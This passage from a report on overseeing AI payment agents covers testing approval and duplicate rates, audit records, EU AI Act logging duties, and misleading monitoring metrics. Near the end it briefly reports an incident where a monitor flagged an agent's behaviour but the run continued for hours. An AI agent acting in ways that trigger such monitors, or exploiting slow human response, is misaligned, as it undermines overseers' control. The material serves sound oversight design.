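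For duplicates, the earlier rule of dividing three by the number of clean trials gives an upper limit on the true rate. After 300 forced retries without a duplicate, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate all 300 would pass only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If one payment in 200 loses its reply, 100,000 payments of $250,000 lead to 500 retries, and a 1% duplicate rate would still mean five duplicates worth $1.25 million. Reducing the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean retries, which software can run overnight.

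Those 3,000 retries need to differ from one another. A standard formula applied to Wang's 1,360 refusals puts the rate of wrong approvals below 0.28%, but he warns against treating this as an error rate for real use. The requests came from 68 designs, each adapted to four kinds of action and repeated five times. If all versions of a design pass or fail together, the study contains only 68 separate tests, and the same formula only puts the rate below about 5%. Testers should therefore vary the amounts, the length of the delays and the timing of each fault.

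Both results apply only to the conditions tested, and an attacker will look for conditions the company left out. A signer who catches 29 wrong account numbers on quiet mornings may still miss an invoice for goods that never arrived, or a wrong account number at month-end. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that planted tests probably overstate how often signers catch real problems, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Likewise, 300 clean retries after lost replies do not show what happens when requests are delayed, which caused duplicates far more often in Li's experiments.

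### What to record for each action

| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent and model version, the permissions it had, the exact action and the evidence behind it |
| Sign-off | What the screen showed, who received the request and when, when each person answered, the decision and reason, and any handover to a deputy |
| Execution | The approval used, the idempotency key, the fencing token, the amount reserved, and the time and result of every attempt |
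| Outcome | The bank's reference, what the bank's list shows, and who closed an unknown outcome and on what evidence |

AWS recommends most of the sign-off fields. Tsipursky adds the version of the transaction shown on the screen, and advises against automatically keeping raw face scans. The agent must not be able to change any of these records. To test the records, someone who had no part in the work should pick ten payments each quarter and try to reconstruct each payment from the records alone.

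The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would likely be high-risk, while one that pays suppliers probably wouldn't. Under *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each result, which makes it possible to audit the Act's two-person rule.

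The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must keep the logs under its control for at least as long, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep the logs with their other regulatory records. Like the two-person rule, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. They begin on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which are AI in regulated products. Six months is too short for payments, since a duplicate may not be found until an annual audit.

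Ordinary software logs may not be enough to show human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that records of inputs, tool calls and errors do not show how people exercised it. This is the paper's reading of the law, not an official one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that an organisation chart is not sufficient evidence, and looks instead for a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

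### How the running measures mislead

After launch, the company can track six figures. Each can look healthy for a bad reason:

| Measure | Looks healthy when | But it may mean | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per signer | The average is low | One person handles the Monday rush alone | The busiest hour for each signer |
| Time per review | Reviews take four minutes | The page was open while the signer did something else | The catch rate for planted requests |
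| Share rejected | Few requests are refused | Signers approve without reading | The catch rate for planted requests |
| Approvals that expired | Few expire | Signers click quickly to beat the deadline | Decisions made in the last few minutes |
| Unknown outcomes still open | None are open | The gateway records timeouts as failures, or staff close them without asking the bank | The evidence for each closure |
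| Duplicates found in reconciliation | None are found | The comparison didn't run, or treats two approvals of one invoice as separate debts | A test list with a known duplicate |

A company can't tell from its rejection rate alone how well its signers catch bad requests, though this is the most tempting measure to trust. Suppose two companies each review 1,000 requests, and signers at both wrongly refuse 1% of good ones. At the first, ten requests are bad and the signers catch nine. At the second, 100 are bad and the signers catch ten. Both companies reject about 19 requests, or 1.9%, but the first approves one bad request and the second approves 90.

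*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if users always approve a certain type of action, developers should consider letting it run without approval. But users may always approve it because they have stopped reading the requests. Before removing the sign-off, a company should plant bad requests of that type and see whether anyone refuses them.

A company should time its response from an agent's action to the moment when the gateway stops accepting the agent's requests. If it measures only how quickly someone opens the alert, it can miss a delay after the review begins. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.
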